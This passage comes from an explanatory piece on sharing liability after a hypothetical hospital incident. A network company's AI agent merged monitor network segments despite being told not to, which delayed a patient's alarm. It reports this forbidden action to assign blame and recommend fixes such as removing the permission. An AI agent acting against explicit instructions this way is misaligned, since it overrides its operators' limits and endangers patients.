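| Network company | Removed the permission to merge, and tested the new model | Yes. Without the permission, the merge could not have happened. |
| Hospital's risk manager | Made sure that somebody at the hospital received the alerts | Very probably. There were more than two hours between the alert and the patient's alarm, and the repair took 15 minutes. |
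| Agent provider | Disclosed the two reports of lost priority rules | Probably not. The medical director had already refused merges. |

The network company's best defence is that it told the agent not to merge the segments and the agent merged them anyway. Microsoft's experience with its own agents suggests that instructions don't reliably prevent such actions, which weakens this defence. The network company also had access controls that could have blocked the merge, but it didn't use them.

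The medical director met her duty because she refused to accept the risk that later caused the injury. The manufacturer had clearly stated the monitor's limits. The model developer had no agreement with the hospital, and the replay does not show that its model was defective for general use, so the investigator makes no finding against the developer.

She finds that the network company bears the main responsibility, because it could have made the merge impossible and missed two chances to do so. The hospital bears a smaller share for letting the danger continue. She recommends that they compensate the patient promptly and then split the cost, with the network company paying three-quarters and the hospital a quarter. Another investigator might reasonably choose two-thirds and one-third, and a court is free to ignore both. The provider pays nothing towards this injury, but it has to correct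 its failure to disclose, which could easily have hurt a patient somewhere else.

The parties should make corrections before they settle who pays. After the ground stop, the FAA had the multicasting feature disabled on more than 60 similar devices while the cause was still in dispute. In the invented hospital example, the network company removes the agent's permission to merge that same evening, and the risk manager has alerts about slow test alarms sent to the ward as well. The provider warns its other customers the next day. The agent may only recommend changes until the new model has passed the tests, and someone other than the network company checks that each correction works.

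The finding would be different if every party had done what it promised. Suppose the medical director had accepted the risk of merges after good tests, the controls and alerts had worked as agreed, and a fault that no reasonable test could have revealed had still delayed the alarm. Nobody would deserve blame, but the medical director would have to explain why she accepted the risk, and the hospital should compensate the patient.

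Without an agreement, as in the original example, the investigator would have to decide what each company should have done without being told. The network company would still be responsible for giving its agent a dangerous permission. But it could truthfully say that nobody had told it about the 40 monitors, and the hospital would probably have to bear a larger share of the cost because it never asked what the agent could do.
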